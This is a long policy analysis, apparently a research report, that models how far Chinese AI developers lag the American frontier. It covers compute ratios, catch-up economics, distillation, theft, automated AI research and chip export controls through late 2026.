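According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen in nearly a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. American companies made every model on that line. For five Chinese models that set national records, the table shows how long before each model's release the line had reached its score. It uses September 2026 data, which put Kimi K3 at 157.3 instead of the preliminary 155.5.

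| Chinese model | Release | Score | Months behind the American trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | 8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.1 |

Some of this variation is noise, since the uncertainty range for K3's score spans five points, or about four months of American progress. But even a stable lag would move up and down, because new models arrive irregularly and differ in quality. At best, it can keep returning to about the same length. That could happen if both countries' resources grow at the same rate, or if something speeds the follower up when it falls behind and slows it down when it gets close.

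### A model with compute alone

The simplest model of the lag is an illustration, since it leaves out distillation, talent, data and luck. Suppose that an AI system's capability depends only on the effective compute used to train it, that both sides use the same methods, and that the leader's training runs always have R times as much compute as the follower's. Each year, both sides' compute grows by a factor of c and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a, so effective compute grows by a factor of c × a.

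If the leader has effective compute E today, the follower has E/R. After L years the follower has (E/R) × (ca)^L. It reaches the leader's present level when this equals E, which means that (ca)^L = R. Taking logarithms gives the lag in years:

L = ln R / (ln c + ln a).

With R = 10 (Pilz and Khan's estimate for the top developers), c = 4.2 and a = 6, the lag is 2.30 / (1.44 + 1.79) = 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months.

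The values of c and a are assumptions. A 4.2-fold annual increase in compute is close to the doubling every six months that Hampton cited. A sixfold annual gain in efficiency is much faster than the older estimate from MIT and Epoch, which is equivalent to about 2.7-fold a year. With a = 2.7, the lag would be 11.4 months. Growth in compute for the largest runs may also have slowed, since GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. If c = 1 and a = 6, both sides advance only through better methods, and the same tenfold shortage causes a lag of about 15 months.

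| Compute ratio (R) | Lag if compute grows 4.2-fold a year | Lag if compute does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 5 | 6.0 months | 10.8 months |
| 10 | 8.6 months | 15.4 months |
| 20 | 11.1 months | 20.1 months |
| 100 | 17.1 months | 30.8 months |

The lag stays constant if the ratio of US to Chinese compute stays constant, however many chips both sides acquire. But a much larger ratio lengthens the lag only slightly. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, doubling the ratio adds about 2.6 months, whether it rises from five to ten or from 50 to 100. To keep China two years behind, the United States would need 635 times as much compute. Smuggling does limited damage for the same reason, because a follower that doubles its compute gains only 2.6 months.

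Nothing in the model keeps the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's constant. If the leader's compute grew 4.2-fold in a year and the follower's grew threefold, the ratio would rise from 10 to 14 and the lag would grow from 8.6 to 9.8 months.

The follower may also learn about new methods late. If its methods are always d years old, its efficiency is lower by a factor of a^d, and the formula becomes

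L = (ln R + d ln a) / (ln c + ln a).

If a follower's methods are half a year out of date, a tenfold shortage of compute sets it back as much as a 24-fold shortage would with up-to-date methods, and its lag rises from 8.6 months to about 12. A follower with better methods than the leader could make up for a tenfold shortage, but its methods would have to be more than 15 months ahead. If the leader's training runs were only twice as large, less than five months would be enough.

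### Is the match with the measured lag a coincidence?

The formula gives a lag of 8.6 months, just above the four to eight months that most evaluators measured in 2026. This is weak evidence for the formula, because the logarithm turns very different ratios into similar lags, and almost any plausible ratio gives a plausible lag. Pilz and Khan's 80% interval for the ratio, from six to 18, gives lags from 6.7 to 10.7 months. Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution, combined a ratio of about seven with an American lead of six to nine months, and the formula gives 7.2 months for that ratio. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the ratio at nine, which gives 8.2 months.

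These ratios also compare countries or companies, but the formula takes the ratio between the training runs behind the best models. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. The ratio of 15 between Google and DeepSeek would imply a lag of ten months. But if an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one and uses 10% of them for its largest run, while the Chinese company uses 40% of its own, the ratio between the two runs is only 2.5 and the lag is 3.4 months.

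The same calculation can estimate the compute gap from the lag. With equal methods and compute growing 4.2-fold a year, a lag of four to eight months implies that American training runs are about three to nine times as large as Chinese ones. If the runs are not growing, American ones are only about two to three times as large. Developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

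The model's omissions include distillation, which shortens the lag, and the leader's secrecy, which lengthens it. These two errors could cancel out, so the formula could still give the right number of months.

### A follower that speeds up when it falls behind

Economists have long studied why some countries and firms stay behind the technological frontier without falling further and further back. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) examines how education affects the spread of new techniques, with American farming as one example. Better-educated farmers tended to adopt innovations earlier because they could judge which were promising, while the others sensibly waited until a neighbour had succeeded. A developer with too few chips to test a risky idea has a similar reason to wait.

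Their first model simply assumed a fixed lag, which was shorter where people were better educated. Nelson and Phelps thought this unsatisfactory, because adoption should also depend on how much there is to gain from techniques that the follower has not yet introduced. In their second model, the follower closes a fixed share of its gap each year. If T is the frontier, A is the follower's level and f is that share, then

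yearly change in A = f × (T − A).

A follower that is far behind has a large gap relative to its own level, so it grows faster than the frontier. As it gets closer there is less left to adopt, and its growth slows until it equals the frontier's growth rate, g. At that point f × (T − A) = g × A, which gives

A = T × f / (f + g).

The frontier was at this level ln(1 + g/f) / g years earlier, and that is the lag.

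Suppose the frontier grows by 2% a year and the follower closes the gap at a rate of 10% a year. The follower settles at 83% of the frontier, with a lag of 9.1 years. If the frontier's growth doubles to 4%, the follower settles at only 71%, but its lag falls to 8.4 years. The follower has a smaller share of the leader's technology but is fewer years behind because the leader advances more each year. If the follower instead closes the gap at 20% a year while the frontier still grows by 2%, its lag falls to 4.8 years.

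This model explains why the lag can stay constant, which the compute formula has to assume. A follower that gets unusually close loses ground, and one that drops back catches up, so the lag returns to its usual length without growth rates having to match by coincidence.

The speed at which the lag returns to its steady value after a disturbance is a rough test of the model. If the frontier's effective compute grows 25-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a follower must close the gap at a rate of about 80% a year to stay six months behind. Half the effect of any disturbance to its position relative to the frontier would then disappear in about two months. After DeepSeek-R1 came within about two months of the American trend, Chinese models took until late 2025 to fall back to a lag of six or seven months. That is slower than the model predicts, but a handful of uncertain scores can't rule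 the model out.

Scaling01 found some evidence that catching up is easier than leading. On Artificial Analysis's index, Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. The index can't go above 100, so progress near the top might look slower than it is, but correcting for this did not change the result. The leader's example may have shown the Chinese companies what to work on. However, they may also have tuned their models to the index, and Scaling01 selected the two fastest-growing companies, so the difference is a poor measure of how strong the catch-up effect is.

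The follower in Nelson and Phelps's model can never take the lead, but only because it can do nothing except adopt what others have found. Its progress stops when the gap reaches zero. The compute formula also rules out a change of leader, because both sides have the same methods and the leader has more compute. Neither model is therefore evidence that a scarcity of compute prevents a follower from leading. Both support the claim that the lag can last, provided that something else keeps the follower from taking the lead.

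### The cost of copying

To keep its lag constant, a follower with a tenth of the leader's research compute has to make ten times as much progress per unit of compute. It can do so if copying discoveries takes sufficiently less compute than making them. In *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995) built a model in which discoveries in the leading economies drive growth everywhere. Followers catch up because copying is cheaper than innovation "over some range", but the cost of copying tends to rise, which slows them down.

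The lag can stay constant if newer methods take more compute to copy, as an invented example shows. The leader uses 100 units of compute a year to find ten new methods. The follower has only ten units a year and must also add ten methods to keep pace, so it can use only one unit on each. Suppose a method that has been widely written about takes half a unit to copy, while one that the leader introduced last month and still keeps secret takes five. If the follower copies only old methods, it can add 20 a year and gain on the leader. If it copies only the newest, it can add two and will fall further behind. Its lag settles at the point where copying a method takes one unit. If methods become that easy to copy after six months, the follower will stay about six months behind.

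The follower will keep falling behind if even the oldest methods take more than one unit of computing power to copy, and it can catch up if even the newest take less than one. A stable lag requires the amount to fall from above one unit to below one as methods age. Tighter chip controls lengthen the lag in this example because a follower with only five units would have to wait until copying a method took half a unit.

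Cheap copying can also weaken the leader. Barro and Sala-i-Martin conclude that where property rights in ideas are poorly defined, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers too much incentive to copy. If Chinese copies took enough customers from American developers, those developers might invest less, and the frontier would advance more slowly. This has not visibly happened in AI, since Anthropic is still rapidly increasing its spending on compute.

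### Drawing level before passing

Chinese developers do more than copy, as DeepSeek's training methods show, so a realistic model has to let the follower innovate. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models industries in which two competing firms both innovate. Each firm chooses how much to spend on research, and spending more makes success likely to come sooner, though its timing is random. The leader moves one step further ahead with each success. The follower can draw level with one success, however large the gap, but it needs a second to take the lead. The easier it is to imitate the leader, the sooner the follower is likely to catch up.

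In the original model both firms are equally good at research, so once they are level, each has an even chance of making the next step first. A shortage of compute would lower a firm's chance. Under Tadepalli's research formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute does research at about 35% of the leader's pace. If the two were level, it would have a 26% chance (0.35 / 1.35) of making the next step first. If the pace of research were proportional to compute, the chance would be 9% (0.1 / 1.1).

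At those odds, a follower that draws level five times has a 78% chance of going ahead at least once in the first case and a 38% chance in the second. A permanent lead therefore depends mainly on preventing the follower from drawing level at all. So far, Chinese models have not drawn level on Epoch's index.

The model also predicts that firms will do the most research when they are level, since one more step would free them from close competition. A firm far enough ahead already earns nearly all the profit it can and has little reason to go further. In AI, this would help China if American developers slowed their research whenever Chinese developers fell back. But the model has only two firms, whereas several American developers are close to one another, so they have reason to keep going even when no Chinese competitor is near.

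It is less clear how well the rule about drawing level first fits AI. Aghion and colleagues assume the rule, and they note that their results about growth would change little if a successful laggard gained a small lead instead. AI models improve in jumps, and one large enough jump could take a follower from behind to in front. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the previous Chinese record-holder, DeepSeek-V3, which was released less than a month earlier. A jump of 9.6 points would have passed OpenAI's o1, then the best American model, and put China in front in January 2025 without any Chinese model having drawn level first. K3 fell further short, improving on the previous Chinese record by 3.8 points when it needed 8.9 to match Claude Fable 5.

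### When success holds the leader back

A new technology can also turn the leader's experience into a handicap. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) models two countries that become more productive with practice. Technology usually improves gradually, and the leading country gets further ahead because it has more practice. Occasionally a new technology appears that has more potential than the old one but works badly at first, and experience with the old one is of little use in running it.

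Suppose that workers in the leading country make 100 units a day by the old method and would make 80 by the new one. Its firms have no reason to switch. Wages in the lagging country are a third lower, so its firms can undercut the leader if the new method yields more than 67 units a day. Since it yields 80, they adopt it, improve with practice and eventually produce more than the leader. Brezis and colleagues give the example of the Netherlands in the eighteenth century, which was prospering from shipping, banking and trade and took little interest in cotton spinning. The poorer English developed it instead.

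They list four conditions for this kind of leapfrogging:

- The follower must have much lower wage costs.
- The new technology must look unproductive to experienced producers.
- Experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one.
- The new technology must eventually be much better.

The first condition fits AI poorly, because the scarce input is compute and China pays more for it. A new technology that needed huge numbers of chips would favour the United States, but one that saved compute could favour China. An American company with plenty of chips might ignore a design that was cheap to run but slightly worse at first, while a Chinese company would have good reason to adopt and improve it.

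The leader's reluctance to switch is also less likely in AI. In the model, whatever one firm learns immediately benefits every other firm in its country, so no firm wants to bear the cost of learning first. An AI company can keep much of what it learns to itself and test a new design on some of its chips while still selling the old one. Brezis and colleagues point out that a well-informed government might gain by paying firms to adopt a technology before it is profitable, and either Washington or Beijing could do so.

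Reasoning models are the clearest recent example of a major change in technology. On Epoch's index, the frontier had been rising by six points a year before they appeared and has risen by 14 since. OpenAI, an established leader with plenty of compute, introduced them. DeepSeek used the transition to come closer to the frontier than any other Chinese developer in the table, and R1 scored higher than OpenAI's preview of o1. But no Chinese model passed the full o1, released in December 2024, until Qwen3-235B Thinking did in July 2025. The new technology briefly shortened the lag but left the order unchanged. One transition can't show that the next will go the same way, especially if the next one depends less on compute.

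### What a permanent lag would require

A follower can stay behind permanently only if the frontier keeps moving. In Nelson and Phelps's model, the gap disappears if the frontier stops, because the follower eventually adopts all the existing technology. This could happen to one capability at a time. Once the leader reaches the ceiling on a task, as with reading handwritten digits, the follower can catch up with time. The leader can then stay ahead only on harder tasks, so "permanently behind" could mean behind on a changing list of capabilities, while the follower matches the leader on more and more of the old ones.

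The leader also has to keep its advantage in compute, but a gradual loss would take a long time to matter. In the formula with c = 4.2 and a = 6, if the leader starts with ten times the follower's compute and that ratio falls by 20% a year, the lag shortens by less than a month a year. The two sides would have equal compute only after about ten years. But if the Chinese government combined enough companies' chips to suddenly cut the ratio between training runs from ten to 1.5, the lag would eventually fall from 8.6 months to 1.5. The follower would then need only a small advantage in methods to go ahead.

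Copying has to stay slower and less complete than it would be with full access to the leader's work. Part of what limits copying is the knowledge researchers gain by working together, which papers and finished models don't fully convey. Brezis and colleagues assume that such knowledge stays within a country, while Nelson and Phelps let the follower draw on the whole frontier. AI falls between the two, because open-weight models and published methods cross borders freely but the leading American companies keep many of their training methods secret. Researchers who change employers can take some of that knowledge with them.

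Finally, the follower's own discoveries have to remain too small or too rare to put it in front. Nothing in these models shows that a shortage of compute would guarantee this forever. A combination of costly copying and occasional original discoveries probably describes Chinese AI better than any single model. That combination can keep the lag near six months for years, but each year there is some chance that a Chinese developer will discover something important enough to end it.

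## What happens to the lag as copying and AI research get faster?

The replication window is the time between a leader first demonstrating a capability and a follower reproducing it. It can shrink because the frontier moves faster, so that the leader passed any given level more recently, or because the follower gets better at copying. Only faster copying brings the follower closer to what the leader can do today.

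Nelson and Phelps's model, in which a follower closes a fixed share of its gap each year, can be used to quantify the difference. Effective compute that grows 25-fold a year has a continuous growth rate, g, of 3.23. A follower with a copying rate, f, of 1.5 would close 78% of its gap in a year if the frontier stood still.

| | g | f | Lag | Leader's effective compute as a multiple of the follower's |
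|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.23 | 1.5 | 4.3 months | 3.2 |
| Frontier moves twice as fast | 6.46 | 1.5 | 3.1 months | 5.3 |
| Follower copies twice as fast | 3.23 | 3.0 | 2.7 months | 2.1 |
| Both | 6.46 | 3.0 | 2.1 months | 3.2 |

The lag in months shrinks in each of the last three rows, but the follower gains ground in only one of them. When only the frontier speeds up, the lag shrinks even though the gap in effective compute grows. When both sides speed up equally, as they might if they had the same new research tools, the lag halves and the gap in effective compute stays the same.

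### Is the frontier moving faster?

Frontier AI capabilities began improving faster in about 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores on its index between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines met in April 2024, and the top score rose by about eight points a year until then and 15 a year afterwards. The date could be wrong by a year, and the 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Still, two lines fitted better than one after a penalty for their extra flexibility.

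Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and judged each curve by how well it predicted later results from earlier ones. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, a collection of mathematics tests, and the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Separate lines for reasoning models and older ones predicted best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics,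 where a computer can check the answers, so progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

Time horizons had been doubling every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that they doubled about every three and a half months among models released in 2025.

All this describes one change of pace, after which the public frontier advanced steadily until the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored within a point of Epoch AI's trend line. By mid-November that line had reached 168, so Fable 5.2's score of 174 was about five months ahead of the trend, though still close to the edge of the range where Epoch expected 90% of new record-holders to fall.

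The evidence of a second acceleration is stronger inside Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main measurement, which used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, put the speedup at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

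When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. The lower figure is more relevant to the lag, because one company can double its pace by catching up with its rivals without moving the frontier twice as fast. METR says the difference may also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

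A similar argument had begun in the spring over Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on LessWrong, held that Anthropic seemed to have made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, listed more ordinary explanations. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and might have just caught up. Or it might have trained an unusually large model, since Mythos cost about five times as much, and no company can repeat such an increase every few months. METR's investigation counts against the second explanation. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

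### Which cause fits the record?

Epoch's scores can help distinguish the two causes. For six Chinese models that set national records, the table shows how long before each one's release an American model had first scored higher, and how many points each one trailed the best American model at release. These lags are based on actual release dates, so they differ from lags measured against the trend line.

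| Chinese model | Release | Lag in months | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 13.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-R1 were each three points behind the frontier, but V2's lag was more than 12 times as long as R1's. The frontier had barely moved in the year after GPT-4, so V2's three-point gap put it more than a year behind. R1 was only a month behind because o1 had just raised the record by six points.

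From V2 to K3 the lag fell by two-thirds while the gap grew, as would happen if the frontier sped up. The same happened on a smaller scale between K2 Thinking and K2.6. Only K3 reduced both. Faster copying would do that, but so would more compute or better research at Moonshot itself. K3's uncertainty range is also about as wide as its gap, so this one result is weak evidence.

METR's time horizons suggest the same for 2025. R1 could handle tasks of about 27 minutes when o1 could handle 39. About ten months later, Kimi K2 Thinking managed 54 minutes and GPT-5 managed 137. K2 Thinking was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. These figures are rough (K2 Thinking's range is 25 to 98 minutes), but they give no sign that Chinese developers were closing the gap.

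A faster frontier therefore better explains why the lag has fallen from 14 months in early 2024 to four or five. The fall is poor evidence that the controls were failing to preserve a lead.

### When chips do the research

In automated AI research, a company runs many copies of a model as agents that write code, run experiments, interpret the results and increasingly decide what to try next. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation.

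Researchers have to speed up by much more than two times to double the pace of overall progress. Cotra reasons that if chips keep accumulating at the old rate, methods must improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

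The volume of code produced suggests a smaller but still large effect. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Automating AI research could undermine the result that a constant compute ratio produces a constant lag. That result assumes that both sides' methods improve at the same rate, however many chips each has. This is more plausible when people do the research, because China has plenty of researchers and their number doesn't depend on its chip supply. If AI agents do the research, a company with three times as many chips can run three times as many agents and give them three times the compute for experiments.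 Its methods then improve faster, so the lag grows every year even if the compute ratio stays fixed.

### What a 3.5-fold edge buys

A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought in October 2026, estimates that this might make the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast.

The square root of 3.5 is 1.87, so the estimate fits a rule in which research speed rises with the square root of compute. This rule allows for the difficulty of dividing research among many workers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that a second copy of the same discovery is worth nothing, so extra researchers help only if they can do different useful tasks at the same time and then combine the results. If speed rose with the cube root of compute, the same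 3.5-fold compute advantage would make research 1.5 times as fast. If speed rose in proportion to compute, research would be 3.5 times as fast. If research could not be divided any further beyond a certain amount of compute, two laboratories above that amount would advance at the same speed, whatever their compute ratio.

Parrack's estimate is cautious about how much a compute lead would speed up automated research. Under Tadepalli's research formula, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, a 3.5-fold edge in compute already makes research 1.8 times as fast when both laboratories have equal human staffs. Full automation would multiply labour by 3.5 as well, making research 3.5 times as fast. The square-root rule implies that large numbers of AI researchers get in one another's way much more than Tadepalli's formula implies.

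The estimate also assumes "equal capability", meaning that both laboratories' AI researchers are equally good. A leader with better models would have better AI researchers as well as more of them, so its research would be faster still. The compute edge is also uncertain. If it were tenfold, Pilz and Khan's average for the top developers, the square-root rule would make American research 3.2 times as fast.

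If the follower copies nothing, a leader that advances 1.9 times as fast adds 5.7 months to the lag every year. A six-month lag would grow to almost 12 months after one year and more than 17 after two.

In Nelson and Phelps's model, copying stabilizes the lag however fast the frontier moves, because a leader that makes more discoveries also gives the follower more to copy. At four times the original growth rate, the follower would be only two months behind, but the leader would have almost ten times the follower's effective compute. Automating AI research therefore lengthens the lag if the leader's discoveries stay secret, but shortens it if they leak at the usual rate, even as the leader gets further ahead in capability.

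A leader with more chips keeps that advantage even when its methods leak. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a method that helps both sides equally leaves the gap in compute as wide as before. Davidson notes that many methods work best in large training runs, so the follower may even benefit less than the leader.

### A decisive lead or gradual effects?

Rhodium Group treats automated AI research as a spectrum. Companies have used AI for years to write code and optimise chips, while models that build their successors without human help are not yet possible but may be close. Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls believe that full automation would give the front-runner a decisive lead. They argue that the United States has a limited time, perhaps months, to use its compute advantage. Others, such as Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, regard automation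 as another step in the normal development of AI and argue that tighter controls would only push China to make its own chips. Both sides have commercial interests, since the controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Nvidia sales.

Much of the dispute is about how fast the frontier will advance, because the same lag in time leaves a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, a follower six months behind is 7 points short. At twice that pace it is 14 points short, and at four times the pace it is 28 points short, about the gap between the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.

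Those who expect the higher speeds can point to METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away. Lifland and colleagues now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They use the term roughly for the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter that, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), included the claim that full automation was close.

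Some evidence also supports the gradual view. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* accepts that automation is advancing rapidly but says it is less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities. Cotra's own reasoning also allows for a slowdown, because as the easy ideas run out, AI's contribution to research has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks that, unlike choosing a research direction, have clear answers.

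Measurements so far suggest that the frontier is speeding up, but not by nearly enough to create a decisive lead. If a doubling in pace spread from Anthropic to the whole frontier, a seven-point gap would grow to at most 14 points. Whether the speedup goes beyond a doubling depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder, and nobody has observed this for long enough to know.

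The United States could also gain from its chips even without a lead in research. Parrack estimates that if American and Chinese models were equally good, American organisations could still run about nine times as many of them. No measurement of the lag would include this advantage.

### If copying took weeks

At the opposite extreme, a follower might reproduce everything within weeks. With f at 26 and the frontier growing at its original rate, Nelson and Phelps's model gives a lag of about two weeks, which leaves the leader with 12% more effective compute. The follower would still never go first, so leadership denial would technically hold, but going first would bring the leader very little. The follower would also be so close that one modest discovery of its own could put it ahead.

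Theft could have this effect for a single model. Parrack warns that China could eliminate much or all of the American lead "overnight" by copying models or secret methods, and that American laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a foreign state. A model's trained parameters, or weights, are a file that can be copied in hours. But the follower would have to keep stealing to stay level. If the follower in the starting example stole the leader's best model and then returned to its usual rate of copying, the leader would be 1.6 times ahead again after two months and 2.6 times after six. The follower would also have fewer chips to run what it stole, although a stolen model that could do research might speed up the follower's progress for longer than these figures suggest.

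Distillation is slower and less complete than theft. American companies began cracking down on it in late 2026, while Washington was restricting rented chips. *AI*, Parekh's (2026) commentary on the combined restrictions, suggests that they could extend the American lead from between three and six months to nine. In Nelson and Phelps's model, lengthening the lag from six months to nine requires the follower's copying rate to fall by about 60%. That is a lot to expect from blocking some accounts, but it is more plausible if the follower also loses chips and much of its progress came from American models. Nobody has measured how much of it did, though *America First*, an essay from mid-2026, proposes measuring the share of any non-American release that derives from public American models.

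### Keeping models back

A developer can also lengthen the replication window by delaying the release of its models. Followers can't distil a model they can't use, and they may not know what it can do. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got the similar Fable 5. If a follower can copy only publicly available models, the whole delay adds to its lag.

| | Lag without delay | Lag with a 105-day delay | Leader's effective compute as a multiple of the follower's, with delay |
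|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.3 months | 7.7 months | 8 |
| Frontier moves twice as fast | 3.1 months | 6.6 months | 34 |
| Follower copies twice as fast | 2.7 months | 6.2 months | 5 |

The same 105-day delay puts the leader much further ahead when the frontier moves quickly. *America First* notes that slower public releases need not slow a company's internal progress much, because the company can keep using its best model for research.

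In practice, the 105 days probably helped less than the table implies. About two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which beat Mythos Preview on one set of hacking challenges. A follower needs only one comparable model to be public, so the benefit of holding a model back usually ends when any company releases one. Holding a model back also costs its developer sales, which pay for chips.

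Secrecy about methods works in a similar way and is cheaper. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. This secrecy protects the lead but makes it harder for outsiders to tell how large the lead is.

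Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. In the starting example, halving the frontier's growth rate lengthens the lag from 4.3 months to 5.4 but reduces the leader's advantage in effective compute from 3.2 times to 2.1 times. The model leaves out the follower's own research, which an American slowdown would not restrain, so the real loss of advantage would probably be greater.

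## What could let the follower draw level or pass?

Chinese companies will probably still have much less compute than American ones in 2030, but how much less is very uncertain. Rhodium Group considered two American policies and projected that American companies would have between 3 and 17 times as much compute as Chinese ones.

In the looser scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the big American cloud providers. The ratio peaks at seven in 2027 and falls to five by 2030, or to three if China also expands its own chip production. In the stricter scenario, the government enforces the limits on rented chips, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The ratio doubles from six to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it reaches 17 if Chinese production grows slowly, but falls to five if production grows quickly.

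The table converts these ratios into lags using the formula based on compute alone, assuming that each year training compute grows 4.2-fold and methods improve sixfold.

| American policy | Chinese chip production | Compute ratio in 2030 | Rough lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | Weak | 17 | 10.5 months |
| Strict enforcement | Strong | 5 | 6 months |
| Looser controls | Weak | 5 | 6 months |
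| Looser controls | Strong | 3 | 4 months |

These lags are more useful for comparing the scenarios than for prediction, because Rhodium compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, while the formula is based on the ratio of compute used to train each side's best models. If training compute stopped growing, the same ratios would give lags of seven to 19 months.

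Strict enforcement adds about four and a half months to the lag if Chinese chip production stays weak, but only about two months if it is strong. American policy therefore matters less as Chinese production improves. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a "muddled path" between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of technology advisers in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.

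No scenario reaches parity by 2030, but that doesn't show the gap is permanent. With strict enforcement and strong Chinese production, the ratio falls by about a quarter each year after 2027. If it kept falling at that rate, the two countries would have equal compute in the mid-2030s.

### Chinese chips and memory

If the American stock of compute doubles every year from 2027 to 2030, the Chinese stock would have to grow 19-fold in those three years to bring the ratio of American to Chinese compute down from 12 to five. Under strict enforcement, China would have to make nearly all the new chips itself.

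Chris McGuire considers it "virtually impossible" for Huawei to catch Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which he wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The total computing power of Huawei's chips would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's output was growing faster. On those figures, Huawei would need to make about 100 million chips in 2027 to reach half of Nvidia's total.

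The main obstacle is lithography, the step that prints a chip's pattern on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China cannot buy. Huawei's supplier, SMIC, uses older machines and exposes each wafer several times, combining several coarse patterns into a finer one. This works, but it is expensive and wasteful. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an Epoch AI analysis (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), reported that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips were usable, compared with about 90% at TSMC.

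Blablová and Rahman also found that the best Chinese chip rose from about a tenth of the arithmetic power of the best Western one in 2018 to a third in mid-2025. A year later the trend seemed to have reversed. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) put Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and said the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, was still weaker than Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

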